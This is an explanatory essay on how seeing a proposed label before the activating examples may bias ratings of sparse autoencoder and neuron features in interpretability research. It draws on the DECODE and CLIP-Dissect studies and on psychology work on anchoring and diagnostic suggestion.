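# How seeing a proposed label first affects ratings of neural network features

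## What is a rater judging when they rate a feature's label?

A neural network converts each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute its output. Engineers don't assign meanings to these numbers, which emerge from training, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they stand for. A common method is to pick one unit in the network, collect inputs that activate it, and describe in a few words what those inputs have in common. A person or a language model then rates how well the description fits. Very few researchers have tested whether the rating changes when the rater reads the description before the inputs. The question matters because such ratings are often the only human check on descriptions that machines write by the thousand.

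### From a number to a label

A *feature* is a unit of a network with a measurable activation. The simplest is a single neuron, but neurons are awkward to describe because most are active in several quite different contexts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for looking beyond neurons. Much of the work since 2023 instead uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second model that rewrites the network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

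Take Gemma-2-9b, an open language model from Google. At layer 31 it holds 3,584 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). The SAE's encoder multiplies this list by learned weights and sets weak results to zero, which leaves a list of 16,384 feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list x:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f₁₆₃₈₄(x)·d₁₆₃₈₄

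Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is a fixed direction for that feature, and b is a constant. Training penalises the rebuilding error and the amount of feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

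Feature 10361 of the Gemma dictionary is active on phrases such as "citation omitted", which lawyers use to mark a reference they have left out of a quotation. The texts on which a feature is active are its *activating examples*, and researchers often look only at those with the highest activation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected descriptions of this feature from three language models and used software to group the phrases that agreed. One group was headed "missing". A *label* is a short description of this kind, which papers also call an explanation, a description or an interpretation.

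The activation is a measurement, so anyone who runs the same text through the same model and SAE gets the same number. The label "missing" is a guess about what the texts with high activations have in common. Popular accounts don't clearly distinguish the two. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature as "essentially a detector that lights up" for a specific concept, which assumes that the feature responds to one concept and that somebody has found the right words for it.

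A feature often has several candidate labels. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists two for feature 8412 from the same Gemma dictionary. GPT-4o mini's label is "terms related to absence or oversight". Claude Haiku 4.5's label begins with "the word 'missing'" and then lists loss, omission and failure. The two labels lead to different predictions about a passage that describes an oversight without using the word "missing".

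No reference answer can settle which is better, because an SAE learns its features without being given their meanings. Templeton and colleagues say they lack a gold-standard way to assess even a whole dictionary. There are also too many features for people to inspect them all by hand. Kim and colleagues put the typical SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features and note that earlier studies usually inspected about a hundred by hand. The SAEs in Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* release have up to a million.

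Language models write most of the labels. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model, though people still wrote better labels than GPT-4 at the time. By 2025, Paulo and colleagues put the price of labelling a million features at $200. Their pipeline gives a language model 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each and asks for a short description. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an agent that drafts descriptions, tests them against the feature and revises them for up to ten rounds. Its main experiment covered 250 features, and two researchers rated a sample of 40. Human ratings in this field nearly always cover a small sample like this, which represents a much larger number of labels that nobody read.

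The spot check should measure *fit*, meaning how well a label predicts which inputs activate the feature and which do not. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a good label in nearly these terms. The inputs that do not activate the feature are easy to overlook. Neuronpedia's figures imply that feature 8412 is active on roughly 5,500 tokens in a sample of about three million. A rater who reads twenty activating examples learns nothing about the tokens on which it is inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues show that a test built only on activating inputs measures only recall, the share of those inputs that the label covers.

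### Three jobs under one name

Papers use phrases like "human evaluation" and "interpretability rating" for tasks that ask quite different things of the rater.

In one task, the rater sees activating examples without a suggested label, and has to find the pattern and write a label for it. Kim and colleagues give two easy cases. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is about mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is about typing errors. The second case is slightly harder than it looks, because the words also suggest letters and post. A rater told beforehand that the theme was correspondence might never notice the spelling. Somebody else still has to decide whether the label the rater writes is any good.

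Most people use "rating" to mean judging a supplied label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for neurons in image models, in which paid online raters see the images that activate a neuron most, along with one or more labels, and rate how well each label matches the set. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar task to a language model, Claude 3 Opus, which scored about a thousand activations per feature against a written rubric.

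The two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues also judged supplied descriptions, in their case of how a feature links its inputs to its effects on the model's output. They sensibly worked without seeing the system's own scores or each other's ratings, and their ratings agreed well with the automated score (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78). But they had to see the description in order to rate it. Their ratings were also opinions. If a rater gives "missing" a 4 out of 5, the set-up includes no correct rating to compare it with.

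The remaining task is telling activating inputs from non-activating ones, and this one has an answer key because the researchers know the true activations. Some versions show raters a label and others don't. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a label and two similar texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it at all, and picked the activating one. With labels from the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct, while guessing would average 25.

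*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a medical version. Five experts read a label and a passage and rated on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active. Their pooled answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The features were a favourable sample because they came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the label. Their rater sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that does not. They did the task themselves on 56 features and averaged 65% correct, where chance is 20%. They conclude that a person can understand a feature well enough to sort examples without a verbal label. That is a fair reading, although two authors who know the field well are not typical raters.

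These differences determine where seeing a label first can do harm. Suppose somebody labels feature 10361 "medical terms" when its extracts are legal. In the two-text task, a rater who trusts the label, as the task requires, performs at about chance, and the label gets the poor score it deserves. A rater asked how well the label describes the extracts might find a malpractice case among them and settle on a 2 or a 3, and nothing in the task would correct that score. The order of presentation is therefore mainly a concern when raters judge supplied labels, and good results on a prediction task do not resolve it.

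### Before or after the evidence

In *label-first* rating, the rater sees the label before the activating examples or together with them. For feature 10361, the rater reads "missing" and then checks the texts for a match. In *evidence-first* rating, the rater reads the texts, records an interpretation (such as "places where a writer has left something out"), and only then sees the label and rates it. The written record is part of the definition because without it a researcher can't tell whether the rater had formed a view before seeing the label. In *label-free* rating, the rater never sees a proposed label, as in the odd-one-out task of Paulo and Belrose.

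Showing the label first seems to be the common arrangement, probably more for convenience than by deliberate choice. The crowdsourced studies that Oikarinen and colleagues describe supply labels and images together, and a Neuronpedia page has the labels at the top. A careful rater can skip the label and come back to it, so raters in a study that presents both at once will differ in which they read first. That would tend to shrink any difference between the study's ratings and those from a procedure that requires raters to look at the evidence before the label.

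The *order effect* is the average rating of a label under label-first presentation minus the average rating of the same label under evidence-first presentation:

order effect = mean rating (label-first) − mean rating (evidence-first)

The feature, the examples and the rating scale must be the same in both conditions. In an invented example, if raters on a five-point scale gave the label "missing" an average of 4.2 when they read it first and 3.7 when they wrote down their own interpretation before reading it, the order effect would be the difference, +0.5. Label-free rating can't be used to calculate this difference because it produces no rating of the label, but it can separately measure whether the feature has a pattern that people can see.

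Seeing a label first could make raters more likely to accept it, but it could just as well make them less likely to. The label "missing" can lead a rater to look for the word itself, which "citation omitted" does not contain. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one expert who had read the label first found few matches and rejected it, then accepted it after a closer look. A reader who had started from the texts and written "things left out" might have accepted it straight away. Across many features, the two effects could cancel, leaving an average near zero even if the order of reading had changed most individual ratings. The spread of the effect across labels is therefore worth reporting alongside the mean.

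An order effect in either direction also doesn't prove that the label-first raters were wrong. A good label can draw attention to something real that a tired reader would have missed, like the misspellings above, and then the higher rating is more accurate. Deciding between the two ratings requires outside evidence of fit, such as how well the label predicts the feature's activation on *held-out examples*, which are inputs that nobody used to write the label.

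Psychologists have named several biases through which an early label could shift a rating. *Anchoring* is the pull of an initial value or suggestion on a later judgement. *Confirmation bias* is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. *Automation bias* is deference to a machine's output.

All of them can be at work in a single rating. Picture a rater who reads "missing", knows that a language model wrote it, and gives it 4 out of 5. Perhaps they took the label as a starting point and adjusted too little as they read. They may also have lingered over the passages that mention omissions and skimmed the others, or had doubts about the match and supposed that the model had seen more examples than they had. Each of these can end in a 4, and the 4 looks the same whichever it was. (A rater who distrusts machines would drift the other way.)

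The order effect combines automation bias and anchoring, plus any effect that writing down an interpretation has on a rater's care and patience. Separating the two biases takes further comparisons. For example, if researchers tell half the raters that a person wrote the label, automation bias should weaken while anchoring stays roughly the same.

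## What happens when feature raters read the label first?

Measuring the order effect would require randomly assigning raters to see either the label or the evidence first. No published study of neural network features seems to have done this, or to have randomly assigned raters to see the label first or not at all. Researchers have instead run studies in which every rater followed the same procedure. The only direct report of how seeing a label early affects feature raters covers just three experts. One of them read the labels first and rejected them too quickly, which would lower ratings rather than inflate them.

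### Labels and images on the same page

The early rating studies dealt with networks that process images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labelled each neuron with one of the 20,000 most common English words, using a model that scores how well a word matches an image. Two evaluators first judged the labels for 500 neurons. They saw each label alongside the ten images that activated the neuron most, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether the description matched "this set of images". "Maybe" covered labels that suited about half of the ten. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of neurons, and one yes and one no for only 2.4%.

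Oikarinen and Weng then repeated the exercise with paid online raters. Three people rated each neuron's label on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The average was 3.57, roughly midway between neutral and "agree".

Oikarinen and Weng also included a check that few later studies have copied. For ten neurons per layer, they replaced the label with a word drawn at random from the list. A rater who looks at the images should usually give this wrong label, or *decoy label*, a 1 or a 2, but the decoys averaged 2.61. They had expected a lower score and took the result as a sign of noise in crowdsourced ratings.

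The high decoy score could come from label-first reading or from careless clicking. A rater who reads "harbour" first may well find something harbour-like in ten photographs, but random clicks could produce almost the same averages. If three quarters of the ratings were random clicks, which average 3, and the rest were perfect, with a 5 for every real label and a 1 for every decoy, real labels would average 3.5 and decoys 2.5. That is an extreme assumption about raters who each had at least 10,000 approved tasks behind them, and some random words will also fit the images by luck. But the decoy score alone doesn't show whether raters were swayed by the label or clicked carelessly. Testing this would require other raters to judge the same decoys after writing down what they saw in the images.

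Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used a similar form to compare four labelling methods. The form showed ten images, then four labels, one from each method. For one neuron the labels were "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns". The rater scored each label from 1 to 5 and then picked the best. The labels were in view on the same form as the images, and the rater recorded nothing before reading them, so putting the images first did not make this evidence-first rating.

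Offering four labels instead of one changes the task. A rater who sees only "grid" may look only for grids, while a rater who also sees "blinds" has to think about what would distinguish the two. If showing a label alone raised its ratings substantially, labels from the same method should score lower when shown with others.

The two studies allow a rough test, because both collected ratings of CLIP-Dissect labels for the same four layers of the same two networks. In ResNet-50, these labels averaged 3.44 when shown alone and 3.67 when shown beside three others. In ResNet-18, the averages were 3.55 and 3.52. Showing other labels alongside therefore did not clearly lower the ratings. The comparison is loose, since the studies used different raters and samples of neurons, and Bai and colleagues discarded about 27% of responses as invalid. It also does not cover raters who form a view before seeing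 any label.

A response was discarded unless the label the rater picked as best was also among those they had scored highest. This rule catches people who click at random, but it can't catch someone whom a label has swayed, because that person will score the label highly and then pick it as best.

Label-first layouts are also used for SAE features. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) presents a method for writing artificial texts that activate a feature as strongly as possible. These texts often look like gibberish. One text, built to activate a Marvel films feature and a magnets feature together, contains the phrase "Stark magnet". Someone who might otherwise see two unrelated words will immediately recognize the reference to Tony Stark if they know both labels.

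In the rating study, raters read a label, then real activating examples, then three artificial texts, each from a different method. They scored how clearly each text displayed the feature's pattern, with a 5 meaning that the pattern was obvious and matched the examples. They did not rate how well the label fit. A pattern may seem obvious to raters because they have just been told what it is, even if other readers would miss it. Seeing the label first would therefore tend to raise the scores of all three methods, which casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the finding that ADAPT's texts were the clearest.

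Cardoso and colleagues wrote the labels themselves because some patterns are hard to infer from examples. Helping raters with these features is sensible, but these are also the features where a label can most influence what a rater sees.

### Raters who write their own labels

Some studies give the rater no label. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a new type of SAE produced features as easy to interpret as those of the standard type. Raters looked at a feature, typed in an explanation of its behaviour if they found one, and marked the feature as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable.

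With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the new type averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that its features were at least comparable to the standard ones, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

These raters had no suggested label to influence them, but their own early guesses could still have affected how they read later extracts. A rater who thinks "legal references" after three extracts may read the next ten as legal references too. A second rater starting from different extracts might have written something else. We can't check this from the study because the numbers of raters and features imply one rater per feature.

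The table sets out who rated what in these studies and in the one by Liu and colleagues.

| Study | What raters worked from | Raters and features | What raters didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and Weng, paid raters | One label with ten images | Three raters per neuron, up to 200 neurons in each of ten layers | No blinding reported |
| Bai and colleagues | Ten images, then four labels | Three raters per neuron, 1,000 neurons | Which method wrote each label |
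| Cardoso and colleagues | A label, then examples, then three artificial texts | Three raters (one an author), 60 features | Which method wrote each text |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | A feature with no supplied label | Five raters for 150 features of Pythia-2.8B, seven for 192 features of Gemma-7B | The type of SAE, the layer and, with one exception, the part of the network |
| Liu and colleagues | Finished descriptions of each feature | Two raters, 40 features | The automated scores and each other's ratings |

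Studies in this field mostly use blinding to keep comparisons between methods fair. Raters who don't know which SAE or labelling method they are looking at can't favour the researchers' own. That was the right precaution for these studies' questions, but it doesn't prevent a label from influencing raters who have read it. They can still look for whatever the label mentions, even if they don't know where it came from.

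The results of Rajamanoharan and colleagues can't stand in for an evidence-first group either, since their raters never judged a supplied label.

### Three experts with the same screen

The DECODE study by Kim and colleagues comes closest to a comparison, although they designed it to test software. DECODE is an interface for diagnosing problems with the labels of SAE features. Three researchers with interpretability experience (P1, P2 and P3) each used it alone for about two hours on the 16,384 features of the Gemma dictionary. They judged a small selection by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

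In Stage 1 of three, the experts compared pairs of similar features to see whether the SAE had split one concept arbitrarily. Kim and colleagues put the best-scoring label above each feature's examples to serve as "an initial interpretive anchor", so all three experts saw labels before examples during the first part of the session.

In stage 2, the expert judged how well the labels fit the feature and marked it as well explained or as needing revision. The screen showed 20 activating examples at the top, with recurring phrases outlined, then groups of phrases on which the three labelling models agreed, and then the full labels with their automated scores. Kim and colleagues intended people to find the pattern in the examples before looking at the labels, but everything was on one screen and nothing enforced the order.

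Features that needed revision went on to Stage 3, where the expert worked out why. The labels might have missed a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, or a pattern of topic or tone. The feature might also have had no pattern. The expert could overrule the earlier verdict if they decided that the label had been right.

In Stage 2, experts P1 and P3 formed a hypothesis from the examples before looking at the phrase groups, as intended. P2 read the groups first and rejected the label "missing" for feature 10361 after finding few matches. In Stage 3, P2 saw that examples such as "citation omitted" expressed the idea in other words, and changed the verdict to well explained. The same thing happened with features 15101 and 5026. Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring and report that P1 and P3 showed no such bias.

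P2 more likely took the label too literally than anchored on it, since anchoring would have pulled the judgement towards the label and P2 ended up further from it. The verdict then depended on how well the label's wording matched the wording of the examples. If the phrase group had been headed "omitted", P2 might have accepted it within seconds. If early labels generally work this way, their effect should vary a great deal from label to label, with literal labels rated more favourably than abstract ones.

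On feature 582, however, P1 could find no concept in the examples, so they borrowed one from a phrase group, "careful examination of records", and checked it against the examples. Several didn't fit, so P1 rejected the concept and marked the feature as needing revision. Ideally, raters would use labels this way, as hypotheses to test. This case also makes the difference between the experts less clear, because P1's final verdict came from testing someone else's idea.

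### Does the reading order explain the reversals?

Kim and colleagues conclude that interfaces should make people look at the evidence first. Three reversed verdicts are weak evidence for this advice, though it may be good. All three came from P2, one of the three experts, who judged 36 features by hand in Stage 2. If each reversal had been equally likely to come from any of the experts, the chance of all three coming from the same person would be one in nine, and the chance of all three coming from P2 would be one in 27. The second figure is the better one only if the researchers had picked out P2's reading habit before they saw the reversals.

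P2 chose to read the label first, and had more experience in interpretability than the other experts, with three years against a year and a half for P1 and one year for P3. P2 was also the only expert who used the automated scores to confirm verdicts, although the scores never changed one. Experienced people may read labels first because they expect to spot a bad one quickly, and may reject more labels for the same reason. Haste is a less convincing explanation, since P2 spent about 45 seconds on each feature in Stage 2 and P3 spent about 47.

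A more serious problem is that the screen changed between P2's two verdicts. Stage 3 showed the examples twice, once with surface patterns marked and once with passages of similar meaning marked. It also expanded the phrase groups, so P2 could read every phrase in a group instead of only its heading. This display was designed to bring out connections like the one P2 had missed between "missing" and "citation omitted". P2 might have corrected the verdict in Stage 3 regardless of what they read first in Stage 2, and a reader who began with the examples might have made the same mistake on the plainer Stage 2 screen.

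The absence of reversals by P1 and P3 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an expert could reverse a verdict only if the feature came up again, and nobody rechecked every feature. Of the thousands of features that needed revision, P1 inspected 34 by hand in Stage 3, P2 inspected 52 and P3 inspected 61, so P1 had the fewest chances to discover a mistake.

All three of P2's mistaken verdicts were too harsh, which is a reason to doubt that early labels only inflate ratings. But we can't tell from these reversals whether harsh mistakes are more common than generous ones, because features that an expert marked as well explained didn't go on to Stage 3. If P2 had read a plausible label, glanced at the examples and wrongly accepted it, no later step would have made them look again.

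An independent answer key could have filled this gap, and Kim and colleagues did build a reference set of 233 features. One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled the features separately, and the author then settled the final answers after consulting the model's reasons. Neither saw the experts' answers, but both worked from the same interface, with the same candidate labels in view, so the reference set may share any bias that those labels cause. P2's hand-made judgements matched the reference set best, scoring 0.65 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category equal weight, compared with 0.63 for P3 and 0.60 for P1. These scores are for final judgements, including the ones P2 corrected, and the experts had judged mostly different features. Even so, there is no sign that P2, who read the labels first, ended the session with worse answers.

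The two ways of reading probably overlapped as well. Kim and colleagues report that for clear features the phrase groups alone were enough for the experts to reach a confident judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that P1 and P3 consistently started from the examples. Perhaps P1 and P3 glanced at the examples, formed a rough idea and then used the labels to decide. Kim and colleagues report no written interpretations that could confirm this.

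DECODE is best read as a well-described case of how a rater can take a label too literally, miss the pattern it refers to and reject the label. The case doesn't show how often this happens or whether reading the examples first would have prevented it.

### Why agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias

Researchers often defend human ratings by showing that the raters agreed. The study by Liu and colleagues has some of the highest agreement in this field. Two raters scored the plausibility of each description on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. They agreed on whether the description passed for 37 of the 40 features.

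Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two people who both pass most descriptions will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.826, which is very good by the usual standards. It implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57% of features. The two raters also worked without seeing each other's answers.

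But both raters had read the same description before giving their verdicts, so if it made a weak connection sound convincing, it could have misled them both. For example, two raters might judge ten descriptions, five of which are right. Both accept those five, along with two wrong ones that are well written, and reject the other three. Kappa is 1 because they agree on all ten, even though both are wrong about two.

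A simple model shows how a shared influence can even improve agreement. Suppose that each rating is a sum of three parts:

rating = true fit + pull of the label + the rater's own error

Suppose seeing a label first pulls both raters' scores by the same amount, which varies between labels, and each rater's errors are independent. If true fit and error each have a variance of 1, then without the pull the correlation between the two raters is 1/2, and the correlation between a rating and the true fit is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With a pull that also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to fit, the raters agree more but are less accurate. The correlation between them rises to 2/3, while the correlation with the true fit drops to 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the pull were the same for every label, say half a point, neither correlation would change, but every rating would be half a point too high.

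The raters in the study by Liu and colleagues may still have been right. Their high agreement shows that they applied the scale in a similar way and weren't guessing, but it doesn't show whether they agreed about the feature or about the description.

The raters also had to classify how each feature's inputs related to its effects on the output, as equivalent, shifted or unconnected, this time without seeing the automated system's classification. Agreement fell to 70%, with a kappa of 0.576. This could be because the raters had no ready-made answer to agree on, or because choosing between three subtle categories is harder than deciding whether a description is plausible. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

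Agreement can look much worse when people write descriptions from scratch. Bai and colleagues tried to score labelling methods against an existing collection of human-written descriptions of neurons in image networks. They found that giving every neuron the label "depictions" matched the collection better than any real method's labels did. They suspected that the human descriptions were noisy and inconsistent with one another, and they stopped using the collection as a standard. Some of the mismatch must come from wording, because two people can see the same pattern and one will call it "grid" while the other calls it "window panes". A supplied label removes that difference by giving everyone the same words, but it may also hide real disagreement about the pattern.

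## How does an early suggestion change a later judgement?

Psychologists have often run experiments that randomly assign what people see before they make a judgement, but feature rating lacks such experiments. Participants in the psychology experiments estimated quantities, examined photographs of patients and listened to recordings, and none rated neural network features. The results can suggest which way an early label is likely to push a rating and which features it will affect most, but not how large the order effect is.

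### A number from a wheel

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen a 10 and 45% among those who had seen a 65, although everyone had watched the number come from a wheel. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

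Hundreds of studies have followed. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 results, about half of which compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), and it stayed large after they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If two groups differ by that much, the average member of the higher group gives a larger estimate than about 80% of the lower group.

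On a five-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the same effect would be about 0.8 of a point. This average is a poor forecast for feature labels, partly because the results varied far more than sampling error can explain. Schley and Weingarten also found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor and the judgement were on different dimensions, as when people read a length and then estimate a temperature. A label such as "missing" is not on the rating scale. The automated scores on the DECODE screen are closer to a numerical anchor, so a study meant to isolate the effect of the label should hide them.

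People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result. A feature rater who settles on a theme after three extracts may similarly adjust too little for later ones, with or without a label.

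### Stopping too soon or finding reasons

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. Someone who starts from 65 decides it is too high, moves down, and stops at the first number that seems plausible. Someone who starts from 10 does the same moving up. If both think anything from 25 to 45 is plausible, the first will answer 45 and the second 25, because each stops at the nearer edge of the range.

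Epley and Gilovich (2001) argued that people adjust from an anchor when they have produced it themselves and know it is wrong. For example, an American asked when George Washington became president might think of 1776, realise that it must have been later, and move forward a few years. However, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor.

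Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. To decide whether the percentage is above or below 65, a person first considers whether it could be 65 and thinks of facts that would fit, such as the large number of countries in Africa. Those facts are still in mind when the person makes an estimate, so it comes out high. A person who considers 10 thinks instead of all the countries outside Africa. This account has critics too, including Bahník (2021), whose paper is titled *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*.

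The dispute matters for labels because the accounts make different predictions. Under insufficient adjustment, a rater who reads "missing" provisionally accepts it, takes off points for each extract that doesn't match, and stops at the first score that seems defensible. Poor labels would then gain more than good ones, which need little adjustment, and raters who took more care would show less bias. (A sceptic who starts from 1 and works upwards would err in the other direction.)

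Under selective accessibility, the label changes which extracts the rater notices and remembers. The effect should be largest when many extracts could pass for a match and small when none could. Extra effort might not help, because the rater could use it to find more matches. This account is also consistent with harsh mistakes like P2's in the DECODE study, since a label may make the rater think only of its literal sense.

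A rating study could separate these two explanations by asking raters to mark the extracts they think support the label before they score it. If the label only shifts the starting point, label-first and evidence-first raters should mark much the same extracts but give different scores. If it changes what raters notice, the two groups should mark different extracts. Nobody appears to have tried this with features, but medical researchers have collected very similar data.

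### What doctors see after reading a diagnosis

*The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (LeBlanc, 2000), a McMaster University thesis, recorded what people reported seeing as well as what they concluded. Twenty second-year medical students looked at head-and-shoulders photographs of eight patients. Each photograph came with a short case history and a tentative diagnosis, which was correct for four patients and plausible but wrong for the other four. The students first looked for signs that could have led to the diagnosis, then listed every clinically important sign in the photograph, including any that counted against the diagnosis.

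Two experienced physicians had agreed beforehand on 21 signs of the correct diagnoses that were visible in the photographs, and on 25 signs of the wrong diagnoses that were absent but that a student might report by mistake. LeBlanc repeated the experiment with 20 residents in family medicine, who had 6 to 18 months of further training.

| Signs reported | Correct diagnosis suggested | Wrong diagnosis suggested |
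|---|---|---|
| Students, signs of the correct diagnosis | 49% | 35% |
| Students, signs of the wrong diagnosis | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Residents, signs of the correct diagnosis | 52.7% | 40.0% |
| Residents, signs of the wrong diagnosis | 8.4% | 23.8% |

A wrong diagnosis made people both miss real signs and report absent ones, so the suggestion did more than direct their attention. After reading "liver cancer", some mistook a man's tan for jaundice, although the whites of his eyes were not yellow. Four of the real signs could easily be mistaken for a sign of the wrong disease. For example, the swollen glands of a boy with mumps resembled the round face typical of Cushing's disease, a hormone disorder. Students misread these four signs 2.5% of the time when given the correct diagnosis and 32.5% of the time when given the wrong one. For residents, the rates were 2.5% and 45%.

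These results fit selective accessibility better than insufficient adjustment, since stopping too soon on a scale of likelihood wouldn't make anyone see jaundice. They are also surprising because most of the photographs were textbook illustrations of the correct disease. But the instruction to look for supporting signs must have strengthened the effect, and some participants may have listed signs they didn't really see because those signs went with the diagnosis. The size of the effect also varied between patients, and for two of the eight photographs, a wrong suggestion did not lead students to report more of the absent signs.

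Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the influence of an early suggestion. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) gave expert and novice radiologists difficult X-ray films paired with invented case histories. The histories changed both the diagnoses and the ratings of what was present on the film.

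LeBlanc's experiments compared correct suggestions with wrong ones but had no group without a suggestion, so they can't show how much the correct suggestions helped or the wrong ones hurt. An earlier study by Hatala, Norman and Brooks, which LeBlanc reviews, included such a group. Medical students, residents and cardiologists read electrocardiograms with or without a case history. Compared with having no history, they were more accurate when the history suggested the correct diagnosis and less accurate when it was misleading. By analogy, reading a label first could make ratings of good labels more accurate and ratings of bad labels less accurate. If most labels in a study were good, the label-first ratings might be more accurate overall.

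### Doubt, and a second opinion

Raters of machine-written labels usually know that many of the labels are wrong. LeBlanc tested whether such doubt helps by pairing some diagnoses with a case history that pointed to a different disease. The 40 students favoured a correct diagnosis in 68.8% of cases when the history supported it and in 41.3% when it didn't. The history had much less effect on what they saw. When shown a wrong diagnosis, they reported about a quarter of the signs of that disease that were absent, whether the history agreed with the diagnosis (27.5%) or not (25.2%).

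The pattern was less clear among 28 residents, who reported 35% of the absent signs when given a matching history and 22% when given a conflicting one. The difference between residents and students was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If feature raters behave like the students, telling them that labels are unreliable would lower their scores but have little effect on how they read the extracts.

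LeBlanc also tried correcting the suggestion. Another 20 students studied each photograph with one diagnosis, then turned the page and read the competing diagnosis before listing the signs. When the wrong diagnosis came first, students still reported 21.4% of its signs, not clearly lower than the 26.5% reported by students who never saw the correct diagnosis. When the wrong diagnosis came second, it raised the share of absent signs reported from about 6% to 14%.

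That second result suggests that the difference between label-first and evidence-first ratings could understate the label's total influence. Evidence-first raters also read the label before they score it, and it can still change what they see when they look back at the examples. However, these students had not written down their own interpretation before the second diagnosis appeared, and doing so might have made them harder to sway.

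Offering a short list of alternatives was no better at reducing the influence of a suggestion. LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues taught novices to read heart traces and told some that each trace showed one of three named conditions and others that it could show any of ten. The suggested diagnosis influenced both groups to a similar extent. The rough comparison of CLIP-Dissect labels shown alone and beside others was consistent with this.

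The medical tasks all involve some ambiguity, but Hannah and Brooks (2006) found that a suggested category substantially biased participants' judgements even with unambiguous items, explicit rules and no time pressure. Participants rated how likely an item was to belong to the suggested category and then categorised it themselves. This procedure is close to label rating because all participants had to do with the suggestion was rate it.

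### Hearing phrases in reversed speech

In the early 1980s, preachers in the United States and Canada claimed that rock records contained satanic messages, audible when the records were played backwards. In *Subliminal Messages* (1985), Vokey and Read tested how listeners come to hear such messages. They reversed recordings of the 23rd Psalm and of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", then listened until they had found 12 stretches, six in each recording, that sounded a little like English. One stretch of the reversed poem sounded like "I saw Satan".

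Students then listened to a recording for one phrase at a time and reported whether they heard it. Half of the phrases came from the other recording. Their answers matched the source of the phrase 84.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After five hearings of the reversed poem, Vokey and Read asked about a phrase that did match it. Of all the students, 83.1% said that they heard it, and 81.5% of those said that they were hearing it for the first time. So about two thirds of the students heard a phrase only once they knew what to listen for, in a recording that they had already listened to several times. (They were relying on memory for the earlier hearings.)

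This resembles a rater who sees no pattern in a set of extracts until they read the label, and then finds it obvious. It also shows that suggestion has limits, because students mostly rejected the phrases from the other recording, which worked like decoy labels. Raters in the CLIP-Dissect study rated their decoys more favourably, perhaps because a single word can match ten photographs in more ways than a whole phrase can match a recording.

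The phrases that students accepted happened to match the sounds, but they were no more real messages than the ones students rejected. Nobody had put "I saw Satan" into the poem. Similarly, a label that fits better than a decoy may still be wrong, as "medical terms" would be for a legal feature whose extracts include a malpractice case.

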